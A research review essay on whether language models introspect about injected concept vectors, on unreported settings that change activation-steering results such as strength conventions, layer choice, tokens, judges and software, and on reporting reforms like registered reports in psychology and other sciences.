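An injected vector may cause false alarms even if trials without a vector produce none. To test for this, researchers have to inject a vector and ask a question whose answer should still be "no". Lederman and Mahowald did this with questions that were closer to the original than Lindsey's. They asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into another model, whether the researcher had given this model the feeling of having hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

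At many layers, Qwen3-235B answered "yes" about the other model as often as about itself. Lederman and Mahowald interpreted this third-person control differently in an earlier version of their paper, but now call that analysis incomplete. They think equal rates suggest a bias towards "yes" from the prompt rather than genuine detection. They therefore base their later tests on layers and strengths at which the model rarely answers "yes" about the other model.

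The bias persisted at layer 30. At strength 6, Qwen reported the feeling of having hands 29% of the time and an injected cow 16.3% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald still see evidence of detection because both rates were below the 53.9% for the real question. But a good part of that 53.9% may come from the same bias.

*Introspection or entropy?* gives a possible reason for such bias. Its author argues that injection makes models less sure of any strong answer. The author also argues that counting "yes" answers can hide this, just as Claude's near-zero misbehaviour rates could hide an effect of steering. For example, if a vector raises the log-odds of "yes" by 4, its probability could rise from 0.03% to 1.8% on a factual question but from 1.8% to 50% on the question about injection.

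This applies to Lindsey's control with unrelated questions and to some of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' controls. On questions with an obvious answer, their injections changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points. A rise from 0.001% to 0.1% would be within that limit, but it is a log-odds shift of 4.6, slightly larger than the 4.4 on the question about injection. On questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, injections raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points. With several prompts, this increase was larger than the increase on the question about injection.

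The post therefore measures how far injection shifts the logit difference between "yes" and "no", the kind of score that Tan and colleagues used for CAA, and compares two questions:

score = shift on the question about injection − shift on the factual question

Across 14 models, with 50 concepts, seven layers and five injection strengths, the average score was 0.013 (95% confidence interval −0.138 to 0.163). The post also reports a test with inverted questions, where the obvious answer is "yes", such as whether the Earth is round. In several models, injection pushed the answer towards "no". A general loss of confidence can explain that, but a simple preference for "yes" can't.

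The average is less decisive than it looks because, as with the CAA datasets, an average near zero can result from large effects in opposite directions. This one combines scores of 4.14 for a small Qwen model and 3.27 for a small Llama with −2.83 for another Qwen and −2.79 for an OLMo model. It also covers every layer and strength in the search, although detection depended heavily on the layer in Lindsey's experiments and in Lederman and Mahowald's.

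The loss of confidence would explain why the version of Gemma without assistant training failed. It said "yes" 42.3% of the time without an injection and between 39.5% and 41.7% of the time with one at the usual strengths. Its answers were already near 50%, so it had little confidence in "no" to lose. But lost confidence alone should only make the two answers equally likely. The assistant-trained version reported 66.1% of injections for the concepts it detected most readily, so something else also seems to make "yes" more likely.

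The internal evidence supports the same conclusion. In trials where Lederman and Mahowald's models answered "no" despite an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times its level without an injection. On ordinary questions with the answer "no", injection lowered that ratio, whereas a general loss of confidence would have raised it. The post measured only final outputs, so both results could be right if the last layers undo some of the difference.

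Macar and colleagues also tested whether some concept vectors are detected because they point partly along a direction that means "yes". They computed the average difference between vectors that Gemma detected readily and those it didn't. Replacing the part of each readily detected vector along this direction with the corresponding part of a poorly detected one lowered detection from 66.1% to 39.0%. Keeping that part and replacing everything else also lowered it, to 44.4%, so no single direction accounts for the reports.

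For 23.3% of pairs of readily detected concepts, the difference between the two vectors triggered a report in either order of subtraction. A single "yes" direction would trigger a report in only one order. But a general loss of confidence could trigger reports in both, so this finding doesn't settle the dispute with the post.

Their analysis of the model's components may help settle this. They describe features in the layers just after the injection that respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features, which otherwise produce a default "no". If the later features also support the "no" to "Is the Earth flat?", the circuit and the loss of confidence may be the same mechanism. If the later features act only on questions about the model's state, the reports are more specific than the post suggests.

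### Is detecting an anomaly introspection?

Even a specific mechanism might detect only that the model's state is unusual. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out that in Lindsey's experiment "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. They added a third kind of trial, in which nobody altered the activations but the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept.

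Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had passed the original two-way test, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections. Both also labelled many of the obsession trials as injected thoughts. That alone could reflect a reasonable reading of the question, since an instruction to be obsessed with something does put a thought in the model, and the models had no better option to choose.

Singh and colleagues then had the models choose among three answers: no intervention, an intervention in the text, or an intervention in the activations. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose activations. Qwen mostly chose no intervention. Gemma3-27B, which had passed the two-way test, also failed this one. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an intervention in any condition, although Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had obtained their highest accuracy with the same model, using a different prompt and procedure.

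The three-way results show that these models couldn't identify the source of a disturbance. They are weaker evidence that the models were detecting anomalies in general, because a model that picks the same option most often in every condition may be detecting very little. Singh and colleagues also accept that a model could monitor its own states without identifying their source. They conclude that current evidence doesn't establish introspection, not that the models lack it.

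In another experiment, Lindsey injected a concept while Claude models read an unrelated sentence. The models could often name the concept when asked about their thoughts and still copy out the sentence correctly. This suggests that they didn't simply mistake the injection for text, but the experiment didn't test whether they would mistake a suggestive prompt for an injection.

In the other, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", in Opus 4.1's reply. The model later called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the "bread" vector into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. Lindsey concludes that the model uses its earlier activations to judge whether it meant to say something. A simpler possibility is that the vector made bread seem relevant to the conversation, so the word no longer looked out of place.

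How much of this counts as introspection depends on the definition. Philosophers and psychologists still debate human introspection, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026). Pearson-Vogel and colleagues require only an accurate report that depends causally on the internal state and that outsiders couldn't produce without special access. By that standard, several open models sometimes introspect about injections.

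Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose a stricter standard for introspection. The process must give more reliable information about the internal state than any third party could get with the same amount of computation or less. A model that detects an injection does better than an observer who sees only the conversation, since that observer can't tell that there was one. But an observer with access to the activations might do better than the model just by checking the length of the activation vectors, and the model would then fail the standard.

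Singh and colleagues also require the model to represent its own internal states as states, and accuracy can't show that it does. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeded a certain length could be very accurate without monitoring itself in any interesting sense. Macar and colleagues' circuit is more complicated than that program, but it could still be just a detector of unusual activations.

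The most recent assessment is Derek Shiller's *LLM Introspection*, published on 4 December 2026 for the research group Eleos AI. Shiller reran the existing set-ups on a wide range of models and tested how much of the results could be explained without introspection. Shiller also examined the relationship between accurate reports and models' tendency to deny having mental states, a tendency that Macar and colleagues had tried to remove. The review calls the overall results "fairly messy" and concludes that explanations other than introspection account for much of the apparent introspection and weaken the case for it.

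That conclusion assumes that current training methods should not be expected to produce introspection by default. Someone who thinks a capable model would probably learn to track its own states could read the same results more favourably. The dispute is about what causes models to report injections, and the effect itself doesn't depend on either assumption. In models from three developers besides Anthropic, injecting a concept leads the models to report an injection under some prompts, usually with few false alarms in trials without one.

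### What Anthropic could release

Shiller thinks the best candidates for introspection are models that outsiders can't test directly, and argues that researchers with special access now have to show that their models differ from the open ones. Singh and colleagues likewise say they couldn't replicate Lindsey's experiment itself. The obstacle, as with the evaluation-awareness tests, is that Anthropic's service doesn't let customers read or change Claude's activations. Lindsey's comparisons also include versions of Claude that Anthropic never released.

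As with GLM-5, an open model's success or failure can't confirm or refute the Claude result. Opus 4 and 4.1 did better than the other Claude models Lindsey tested, so they may have an ability that the open models lack. But they may instead produce the same kind of report by the same means as the open models, and outsiders can't tell which is true from a success rate.

Running the open-model controls on Claude would provide the most useful new evidence. In Lindsey's experiment, the vector stayed active throughout the reply, so it could have caused the model to name the concept after it had said "yes". Requiring the model to report the injection before naming the concept doesn't rule this out. If Opus 4.1 still named the right concept when the injection stopped at the end of the prompt, and said "yes" to the matching word much more often than to an unrelated one, the explanation based on Qwen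 would not fit Opus 4.1. The question about another model and the three-way test would show whether Opus 4.1's reports are specific to its own activations.

Anthropic could run these tests without releasing weights, and outside researchers could make them more credible by choosing the concepts and prompts in advance. Macar and colleagues, several of whom work with Anthropic, have published code for open models. Running the same code on Claude and Gemma would remove many of the differences that make the current rates hard to compare.

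Anthropic may already have some of the missing evidence. If it released every reply for each concept, layer and strength, with the judge's verdicts, others could recount the successes and see how much the 20% depends on the chosen setting. They could test the loss-of-confidence explanation directly if they had the logits for "yes" and "no" at the first word of the answer, with and without injection, including for the unrelated questions. The lengths of the vectors and of the activations they were added to would let other teams steer an open model with comparable strength.

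Even with these records, outsiders would still rely on Anthropic's own runs. A restricted service could let approved researchers submit a prompt, concept, layer and injection strength, and return the model's reply with a few logits. They could then test explanations Anthropic hadn't thought of, for example by asking a new control question, without seeing the weights or the full activations.

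## Settings that change a steering result and often go unreported

Another team would need to know the length of the original vectors to match Lindsey's injection strength of 2 in an open model. Missing or mismatched settings have also complicated other retests, including Turner and colleagues' test of the anger vector on Llama-13B and Da Silva and colleagues' first runs with function vectors. Unreported settings make a successful result hard to repeat, and a failure at a single setting is weak evidence against a method.

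### A catalogue of the choices

Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, list the settings that a team has to choose when it steers a model. They count 14, although their table has 15 entries:

| Stage | Settings |
|---|---|
| Contrast pairs | How to pair the texts; number of pairs; model |
| Computing the vector | Method; the method's own settings; component to read; token to read |
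| Steering | Formula; component to change; layers; dimensions; strength; whether the strength adapts to the input; tokens to change; decoding (temperature, length, replies per prompt) |

The list leaves out the judge and the software. It mentions the chat template only as part of the choice of token.

One experiment shows how much a result can depend on two settings, the steering method and its strength. Researchers steered OLMo-2-7B, an open model, to write unfaithful, toxic, hallucinated or sycophantic responses, trained a detector on those responses, and tested it on real examples. They tried 112 combinations of behaviour, method and strength. Only 29 produced a better detector than one trained on responses from a prompted model.

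### Three meanings of "strength 0.3"

Suppose a paper reports a strength of 0.3. The steering vector has length 3, and activations at the chosen layer typically have length 100. The size of the push depends on what the software multiplies by 0.3:

| Convention | Length of the added vector | Share of the activation's length |
|---|---|---|
| Raw vector | 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 | 0.9% |
| Vector first scaled to length 1 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.3% |
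| Strength as a share of the residual stream | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 30% |

The largest push is 100 times the smallest, and researchers use all three conventions. For example, Luo and colleagues scaled their vectors to length 1, while Anthropic defined strength for Claude Opus 4.6 relative to the average activation in the middle layer. Someone who guesses the wrong convention could conclude that a good vector does nothing, or that it turns the output to gibberish.

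Deshpande and colleagues tested CAA vectors both raw and scaled to length 1. The table gives the scores of the resulting hallucination detectors, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Strength | Raw vector | Vector of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.99 |

The two vectors point the same way at each layer, yet raising the strength from 0.4 to 1.0 ruined the detector in one case and improved it in the other. The team steered at every layer, so scaling each layer's vector to length 1 changed the balance between layers as well as the overall size.

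The number of steered layers also affects how to interpret the strength. On unfaithfulness, the best detector from steering at a single layer used a strength of 9 at layer 6 and scored 0.692. The best from steering at all 32 layers with the same kind of vector used a strength of 0.7 and scored 0.697. Each layer adds to the same running sum, so 32 pushes of length 0.7 add up to 22.4 if they all point the same way and to about 4 if they are perpendicular to each other. The two settings may therefore be much closer than 9 and 0.7 are.

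Depth matters too. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, note that activations tend to grow from layer to layer. If they have length 50 at an early layer and 200 at a late one, a push of length 10 is 20% of the first and 5% of the second. Deshpande and colleagues' single-layer results for unfaithfulness fit this pattern:

| Layer | Strength 9 | Strength 17 |
|---|---|---|
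| 6 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 17 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

A team that tried only strength 9 would choose layer 6 and dismiss the other two. At strength 17 it would do the reverse.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) gives enough detail to avoid these problems. Jalal-Kamali steered Llama-3.3-70B towards asking a clarifying question instead of answering. He added a vector of length 1 at layer 40, at every token, with strengths of 3, 6 and 12 in both directions. The paper reports a median activation length of 12.1 at that layer, so a strength of 12 adds a vector about as long as a typical activation. The share of replies that asked for clarification rose steadily from 0% at −12 to 40% without steering and 86% at 12.

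### One vector that steers for four tasks

Even when the units are clear, changing the strength may change which behavior a vector produces, not just how strong the effect is. Hewitt used gradient descent to train a single vector that steers a model for four tasks, one of which was writing with negative sentiment. Each task has its own strength, at which the vector steers for that task and not the other three. Hewitt also trained two vectors for two tasks, and adding them together steered the model for an unrelated third task.

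This is possible because the layers after the steered one don't have to respond in proportion to the push. As a simple illustration, let x be the strength and suppose a later layer computes

f(x) = max(0, x − 1) − 2 max(0, x − 2) + max(0, x − 3)

The function f is 0 up to x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 2, and is 0 again from x = 3 onwards. A behaviour that depends on f would appear at steering strength 2 but not at 1 or 4. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of simple units with similar kinks or curves, so training can find a direction that activates different combinations of them at different strengths.

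Hewitt designed the vector to have this property, so the result doesn't show that averaged vectors such as CAA's have it too. Jalal-Kamali's vector was an average difference, and its effect increased steadily over the whole range. Hewitt anticipates the objection that trained vectors are unnatural and replies that averages of activations are odd too. Hewitt thinks anyone who relies on the distinction should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes these counterexamples.

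Whoever is right about naturalness, a test at one strength can't establish what the same vector does at another. Tan and colleagues' steerability score would also be uninformative for Hewitt's vector, because a single slope would average over four unrelated effects.

### The text and the token behind the vector

Before computing a vector, researchers choose a text to run through the model and a token at which to record the activation. In *Where Steering Signals Come From* (July 2026), Ye, Ran and colleagues tested how much these two choices matter. They steered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters towards 20 targets, such as mentioning coffee, sounding angry, refusing to answer and talking nonsense. They used the same methods to build and add the vector throughout. A judge model counted a reply as a success if it showed the target and was readable.

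| Source text | Activation of the last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The last token works better than the average over tokens when the text stops before the answer, but worse when the text includes the instruction and an answer. A paper that describes the text but not the token choice therefore omits a setting that can change the success rate by a factor of 1.7.

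These are the best scores Ye and colleagues found over a range of layers and strengths. They warn that such scores may overstate what a single preselected setting would achieve, so they repeated the main comparisons with held-out selection, using five random splits of the questions. They also included a richer source text, which combined the instruction with three worked examples and stopped mid-reply, just before the target word. The table shows the gain in success rate over averaging the answer alone, with uncertainty intervals in brackets.

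| Model | Instruction and question, same questions | Instruction and question, held-out | Instruction, examples and unfinished reply, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.217 | 0.198 (0.147 to 0.249) | 0.253 (0.192 to 0.315) |
| Qwen | 0.313 | 0.287 (0.219 to 0.354) | 0.414 (0.325 to 0.492) |
| Gemma | 0.305 | 0.281 (0.208 to 0.348) | 0.320 (0.251 to 0.388) |

Choosing settings on held-out questions reduced the gains by less than 0.03, so the choice of source has a real effect. Choosing the best settings on the same questions used for scoring probably inflated both scores in each comparison, and most of that inflation cancelled out when Ye and colleagues took the difference.

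The most useful activations may come from just before the model produces the behaviour, rather than from text in which the behaviour has already appeared. In tasks such as giving the opposite of a word, vectors averaged over text containing the answer did much worse than vectors read just before the answer. Once the model has answered "big" with "small", it has nothing left to work out. A method based on this idea takes the activation at the end of the unfinished reply and subtracts the activation for the same question and reply without the instruction and examples. With averaging, this method raised Gemma's success rate to 0.86, compared with 0.60 for ordinary contrast pairs.

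Hundia and colleagues found a smaller gap in November. Averaged over their five behaviours and three models, the best layer's free-text score was 0.95 when they took activations from the last token of the prompt, 0.89 when they averaged them over the response, and 0.71 when they took them from the last token of the response. They always subtracted activations for the opposite behaviour, whereas some of Ye and colleagues' vectors used only examples of the target behaviour, which may explain part of the difference between the studies. But the choice of tokens could still decide an individual result. With activations averaged over the response, the survival-instinct score of Qwen3.5-9B rose only from 0.39 to 0.45, so a team that used only this method would have concluded that the behaviour can hardly be steered in this model. With the last token of the prompt, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.99.

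Braun et al. tested seven ways of writing contrast prompts on multiple-choice questions and found no clear winner. The source may still matter in other settings, because in multiple-choice questions a single token carries the whole answer and the distinction between before and after matters much less.

The number of contrast pairs can greatly affect the result when there are very few of them. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) steered two Llama 3 models at strength 2 and measured their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Vectors made from a single pair lowered the score by 31% in the 8-billion-parameter model and by 60% in the 70-billion-parameter model. With 55 pairs, the smaller model's score did not fall, and the larger model's fell by 7%.

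### Choosing the layer

A layer that works well in one model may not work well in another, even at the same relative depth. Hao and colleagues found that CAA worked best at layer 15 of 32 (47% of the way through) in the smaller Llama 3 model and at layer 29 of 80 (36%) in the larger one. Steering increased the target behaviour up to a strength of about 2 in the smaller model and about 6 in the larger one. However, they compared layers only at strengths of 1 and −1, and the OLMo results show that the best layer can change with the strength.

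*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* reports the opposite trend in an informal test on Gemma 3 models, where the range of workable strengths shrank as the models grew. The steering was meant to make the models misidentify a bird, but the largest ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. This is weak evidence about size, because the vector came from a single contrast pair and a well-known fact may be unusually hard to override. Still, it is another reason not to assume that a range found in one model will suit another.

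Hundia and colleagues' full search covered 22 layers and five strengths, which took 110 runs for each behaviour in each model. To shorten the search, they ranked the layers by the separation measure d′, which requires no steered runs because it uses only the training activations.

Trying the three top-ranked layers took 15 runs and usually recovered nearly all of the best layer's improvement. Trying only the top-ranked layer took 5 runs and recovered a median of 83% of that improvement in multiple choice. In free text, the top-ranked layer alone recovered 89% with vectors averaged over the response, 80% with the last token of the prompt, and 33% with the last token of the response. The choice of token therefore affects how easy it is to find a good layer and how well steering works at that layer.

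Some clear failures don't show in the medians. For hallucination questions in Gemma-2-9B, the top three layers gave an accuracy of 0.76, against 0.96 for the best layer. The test sets were also small, with 50 multiple-choice questions and 32 free-text prompts, so a single question changes multiple-choice accuracy by 0.02. But Hundia and colleagues chose layers and strengths on separate validation questions, which avoids a bias that affects many searches.

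### Why the best layer looks better than it is

The bias arises when researchers report the winning layer's score on the same questions that made it win. Suppose steering has no effect at any layer and the model answers half of all such questions correctly. A team tests 32 layers on 100 questions. The standard error of each layer's accuracy, meaning its typical chance deviation from 50%, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

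or 5 percentage points. If the layers' errors are independent, the highest of 32 scores lies about 2.07 standard errors above the average. The best layer's expected accuracy is therefore about

50 + 2.07 × 5 ≈ 60%

The team would report a 10-point gain from a vector that has no effect. If it also tried five strengths at each layer, it would choose from 160 scores, and the expected gain would rise to about 13 points.

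Real errors aren't independent. Every layer faces the same 100 questions, and the model will answer many of them the same way wherever the vector goes in. Neighbouring layers are likely to be especially similar. If ρ is the correlation between any two layers' scores, the expected bias becomes

2.07 × 5 × √(1 − ρ)

With a correlation (ρ) of 0.75, the bias is about 5 points instead of 10. If steering never changes an answer, all layers have identical scores, ρ is 1, and there is no bias. Ten points is therefore close to an upper limit for this example, and the actual bias depends on how much the answers vary between layers.

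Testing the chosen layer on held-out questions removes the selection bias, however correlated the layers' scores are. A layer that was chosen only by luck has an expected accuracy of 50% on those questions. With 100 questions, the held-out score still has a standard error of 5 points, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. The held-out questions have to be new, because scores on reworded versions of the original questions would share some of the same chance error.

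The same reasoning applies to any other search. Feng and colleagues steered a sample of 32 of the 128 dimensions in one attention head of Llama-2-7B-Chat, one at a time. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the model's accuracy was 70.5% without steering, 73.7% when they steered the whole head, and 74.5% with the best single dimension. Even with 3,000 questions and no true effect, the best of 32 independent scores would be about 1.7 points too high. Chance could easily explain the single dimension's lead of 0.8 points over the whole head, but not its gain of 4 points over the unsteered model. Feng and colleagues' final method ranks dimensions by how consistently their values differ between the two texts in each contrast pair, instead of using this search.

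### Steered tokens and chat templates

With a 200-token prompt and a 50-token reply, steering at every token changes 250 activations per layer. Steering only the reply changes 50, and Turner and colleagues' wedding vector changed one. All three can be described as adding a vector at one layer. Jalal-Kamali steered every token, while Ye and colleagues steered only during generation. The choice of tokens can affect one outcome and not another. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, stopping the steering at the end of the prompt made Qwen worse at naming injected concepts but hardly changed how often it reported an injection.

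A chat template is the fixed text that software puts around each message to show who is speaking. It determines which token comes last before the reply, and so which token a paper means by "the last token". In Hundia and colleagues' multiple-choice prompts, that token was an opening bracket after the word "Answer", while in a typical chat template it is a line break or a marker for the start of the model's turn.

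Ye and colleagues measured how much of the activation at this point is unrelated to the target. They compared their full prompts with versions that kept the final question and unfinished reply but dropped the instruction and examples. The cosine similarity between the two activations was 0.82 in Qwen, 0.77 in Gemma and 0.55 in Llama. Much of the activation therefore reflects the question, the layout and the start of the reply. Subtracting one text's activation from another's removes the layout's contribution only if both texts use the same template. Deshpande and colleagues include the template in their catalogue but don't measure the effect of changing it. A comparison that varied only the template would take little compute.

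### Decoding, judges and software

Hao and colleagues and Jalal-Kamali always took the model's most probable token, which makes a run easy to repeat but can hide shifts in probability. Deshpande and colleagues sampled one reply per prompt at temperature 1, which uses the model's probabilities unchanged. They let replies run to 256 tokens because they expected the shorter limits common in earlier work to hide failures that appear late. They also found that replies to different prompts became more alike as steering strength increased in seven of eight combinations of model and behaviour, an effect that scoring replies individually doesn't measure.

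The wording of the judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. Jalal-Kamali had a panel of six models relabel 216 replies. The replies came from prompted rather than steered models, but the same panel also judged the steering experiment. The new labels matched the old ones 96.3% of the time with the original instructions, and 86.6% of the time when the instructions omitted a field describing what each item was meant to test. The difference was largest, at 16.7 points, in the category with the finest distinctions.

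Changing the judge seems to affect absolute scores more than comparisons between methods. When Ye and colleagues had Gemma-3-27B rescore six of their sources, success rates generally rose, but averaging the answer alone still came last in all three models. Their usual judge agreed with independent labels on 87% of a sample, so a success rate from one judge could be off by several points.

Results scored by a judge also need a fluency check. Hundia and colleagues saw that at high strengths their judge could misclassify nonsense as hallucination, which would make a failed setting look like a success. They accepted a strength only if more than 28 of 32 replies were reasonably fluent.

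There is little evidence on how software affects steering results. Jalal-Kamali compared replies from a company's hosted copy of Llama-3.3-70B with replies from the published weights. In 48 of 50 pairs, both replies received the same label, so the difference between the two systems hardly affected this behaviour. But that test used ordinary text generation, whereas steering code must also access the model's internals. A change to the Hugging Face library disrupted this step in Da Silva and colleagues' task-vector tests.

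Programs can number the same layer differently. In that library's list of stored activations, entry 0 is the input to the first layer, so entry 13 is the output of the thirteenth layer. In a program that numbers the layers themselves from 0, the thirteenth layer is layer 12. Two teams that both report "layer 13" may therefore have steered at neighbouring layers.

### What the original papers report

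The table compares what five of the original papers report. Most of the information is in the papers themselves, and the exceptions are marked.

| Setting | CAA | DoLa | Function vectors | AxBench | Concept injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 13 in the 7B model | A range, from which the program picks a layer for each token | About a third of the way through | 10 and 20 (2B); 20 and 31 (9B) | About two thirds of the way through; exact number omitted |
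| Strength | −1 and 1, with vectors rescaled to a common length | No vector; token cut-off of 0.1 | 1 | Best of 14 for each concept | 2 or 4; vector length omitted |
| Activation used | At the answer letter | At each new token | Average at the last token of prompts with examples | Average over responses | Just before the reply |
| Scoring | Probability of the answer letter | Missing softmax disclosed only in an appendix | Accuracy | LLM judge, three ratings | LLM judge, four conditions |
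| Library version | – | 4.28.1, in the code | – | – | – |

All five papers describe the layer and strength in some form, but these descriptions don't always determine the result. Lindsey gives strengths without a vector length, and when Da Silva and colleagues retested DoLa on Llama 7B with its stated cut-off, they did not get the published score.

AxBench gives one of the more complete descriptions of its settings, and its developers released their data. Yet Arad and colleagues got much higher scores when they reran its SAE steering. Running both teams' versions of the steering step on the same instructions, with the same judge, would show whether the difference came from that step.

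## What reporting reforms did in other sciences

Like steering researchers, researchers in psychology, medicine, brain imaging and machine learning have found that results depend on settings the papers leave out. In each field, they have tried to solve this problem by changing how they report their work. The reform with the most encouraging evidence is the registered report, in which a journal accepts a study before anyone knows the results. Checklists and badges seem to have helped less, partly because journals and conferences often don't check whether authors comply.

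### Flexible analysis in psychology

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) reported an experiment in which listening to a song appeared to make people younger. Twenty students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track, then gave their dates of birth. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, the average age was 20.1 in the Beatles group and 21.5 in the other group. The p-value was 0.040, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 4% of the time. Psychologists usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

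The students were real and everything in the report was true, but the team got its absurd result by exploiting choices that researchers routinely make and rarely disclose. To measure the effect of these choices, the team simulated 15,000 random samples with no real effect and counted how often at least one analysis was statistically significant.

| What the researcher may do | False positives |
|---|---|
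| Use either of two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender or not | 11.7% |
| Drop one of three conditions or keep them all | 12.6% |
| All of the above | 60.7% |

A stricter threshold would not solve the problem, since all four choices together still gave false positives in 21.5% of samples at the 1% level. The best of 32 layers looks better than it is for the same reason. With k independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% for ten tests.

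Simmons and colleagues proposed disclosure as the remedy. Authors would decide in advance when to stop collecting data, list every variable and condition, and report the results with and without any exclusions or adjustments. They also asked reviewers to tolerate imperfect results, because demanding perfect ones rewards authors for hiding results that don't fit.

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) gave more direct evidence than simulations can of how many published findings are false. The collaboration repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, using the original materials where possible. Of the original studies, 97% had significant results, compared with 36% of the replications. If the original effects had all been real and as large as reported, about 89 replications should have succeeded, but only 35 did. On average, the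 effects in the replications were half as large as in the original studies.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) found a similar pattern across the social sciences. It tested claims from 164 papers and replicated 49% of them, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10 in the replications. The success rate ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 definitions of success. van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, examined most of these definitions and found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to decide whether the replication succeeded. Steering tests on 50 questions probably have the same weakness. The 164 papers date from 2009 to 2018, so the results provide little evidence about whether later reforms helped.

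### Preregistration and registered reports

In preregistration, researchers post their hypotheses, design and analysis plan online before they see the data. Readers can then tell planned analyses from those the researchers thought of afterwards.

Even when a study's plan is public, a journal can reject the study for finding no effect, or the researchers may never submit it. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials were published, but only 48% of negative ones.

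Registered reports address both problems. Reviewers assess the plan before data collection, and the journal commits to publishing approved studies whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer it. *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) describes an earlier version that a parapsychology journal introduced in the mid-1970s.

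Two comparisons suggest that the journal's commitment matters more than the public plan. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues) looked at the first hypothesis in each paper. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) left out registered reports and matched each preregistered study with a similar one that wasn't preregistered.

| Comparison | With the reform | Without it |
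|---|---|---|
| Registered reports (71) and ordinary papers (152) | 44% positive | 96% positive |
| Preregistered studies (193) and matched studies (193) | 69% positive | 68% positive |

The two rows count results differently, so 44% and 69% aren't directly comparable. But registered reports had far fewer positive results than ordinary papers, while preregistration alone made no visible difference. Some of the gap in the first row may exist because researchers prefer registered reports for hypotheses they doubt. Even so, the 96% positive rate in ordinary papers seems too high to reflect how often psychologists' first hypotheses are right.

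The preregistered studies were better planned. Their median sample was 216 people, compared with 116 in the others, and 55% calculated in advance how many people they needed, compared with 23% of the others. Larger samples detect more real effects, which could have hidden a drop in false positives, but adjusting for sample size didn't change the result.

*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared registered reports with ordinary papers on similar topics and rated the registered reports as more rigorous and no less novel. These ratings offer some reassurance to researchers who worry that fixing the plan in advance leaves no room for unexpected discoveries. Authors may also add exploratory analyses after they see the data, as long as the main plan stays essentially the same.

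The objection is stronger for early steering work. Nobody could have specified in advance which layer to steer to make GPT-2 XL write about weddings, and a journal's review of the plan might take longer than the experiment. A sensible compromise is to explore on one set of prompts, then fix the settings and publish a plan before testing them on new prompts or another model. This still protects against flexible analysis, but it doesn't commit a journal to publishing the result if the method fails.

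*Psychology needs to get tired of winning* makes a more basic objection, that psychology might only accumulate unconnected facts even if every finding replicated. The same could happen with steering. A reliable list of vectors that work would help users but wouldn't explain why other vectors fail.

### Reporting every reasonable analysis

Researchers who preregister a study choose one analysis in advance. In a multiverse analysis, which Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed in 2016, researchers instead run every combination of reasonable choices and report all the results. With three rules for excluding outliers, two outcome measures and two sets of adjustments, there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 analyses. An effect that appears in 11 of them hardly depends on those choices, and if it appears in only two, readers can see which choices produce it.

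Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson developed a related method, specification-curve analysis. Researchers sort the estimates from smallest to largest, plot them above a chart of the choices behind each one, and then test the whole set at once. The 12 analyses use the same data, so their p-values can't be combined as if they were independent. One solution is to shuffle the data so that any real link disappears, rerun all 12 analyses, and repeat this many times. If nine of the original analyses were significant and only 1% of the shuffled datasets produce nine or more significant results, chance is an unlikely explanation for the original set.

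Both methods depend on which analyses count as reasonable. A team can weaken an unwelcome result by adding poor analyses, or protect a result it favours by leaving out good ones. A steering multiverse would also need to separate settings that a user can tune from those that should make no difference, since a vector that fails at most layers may still be useful at the right one.

Giving the same data to many independent analysts avoids relying on one team's judgment of which analysis is reasonable. In a 2020 neuroimaging study led by Rotem Botvinik-Nezer, 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on the same brain scans, and no two teams analysed the data in the same way. On five of the hypotheses, between 21% and 37% of teams reported a significant result, so the published finding would have depended heavily on which team wrote the paper. The teams' intermediate maps of brain activity often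 agreed much more than their conclusions did, so much of the disagreement came from late steps, such as deciding how much activity in a region counts as support for a hypothesis.

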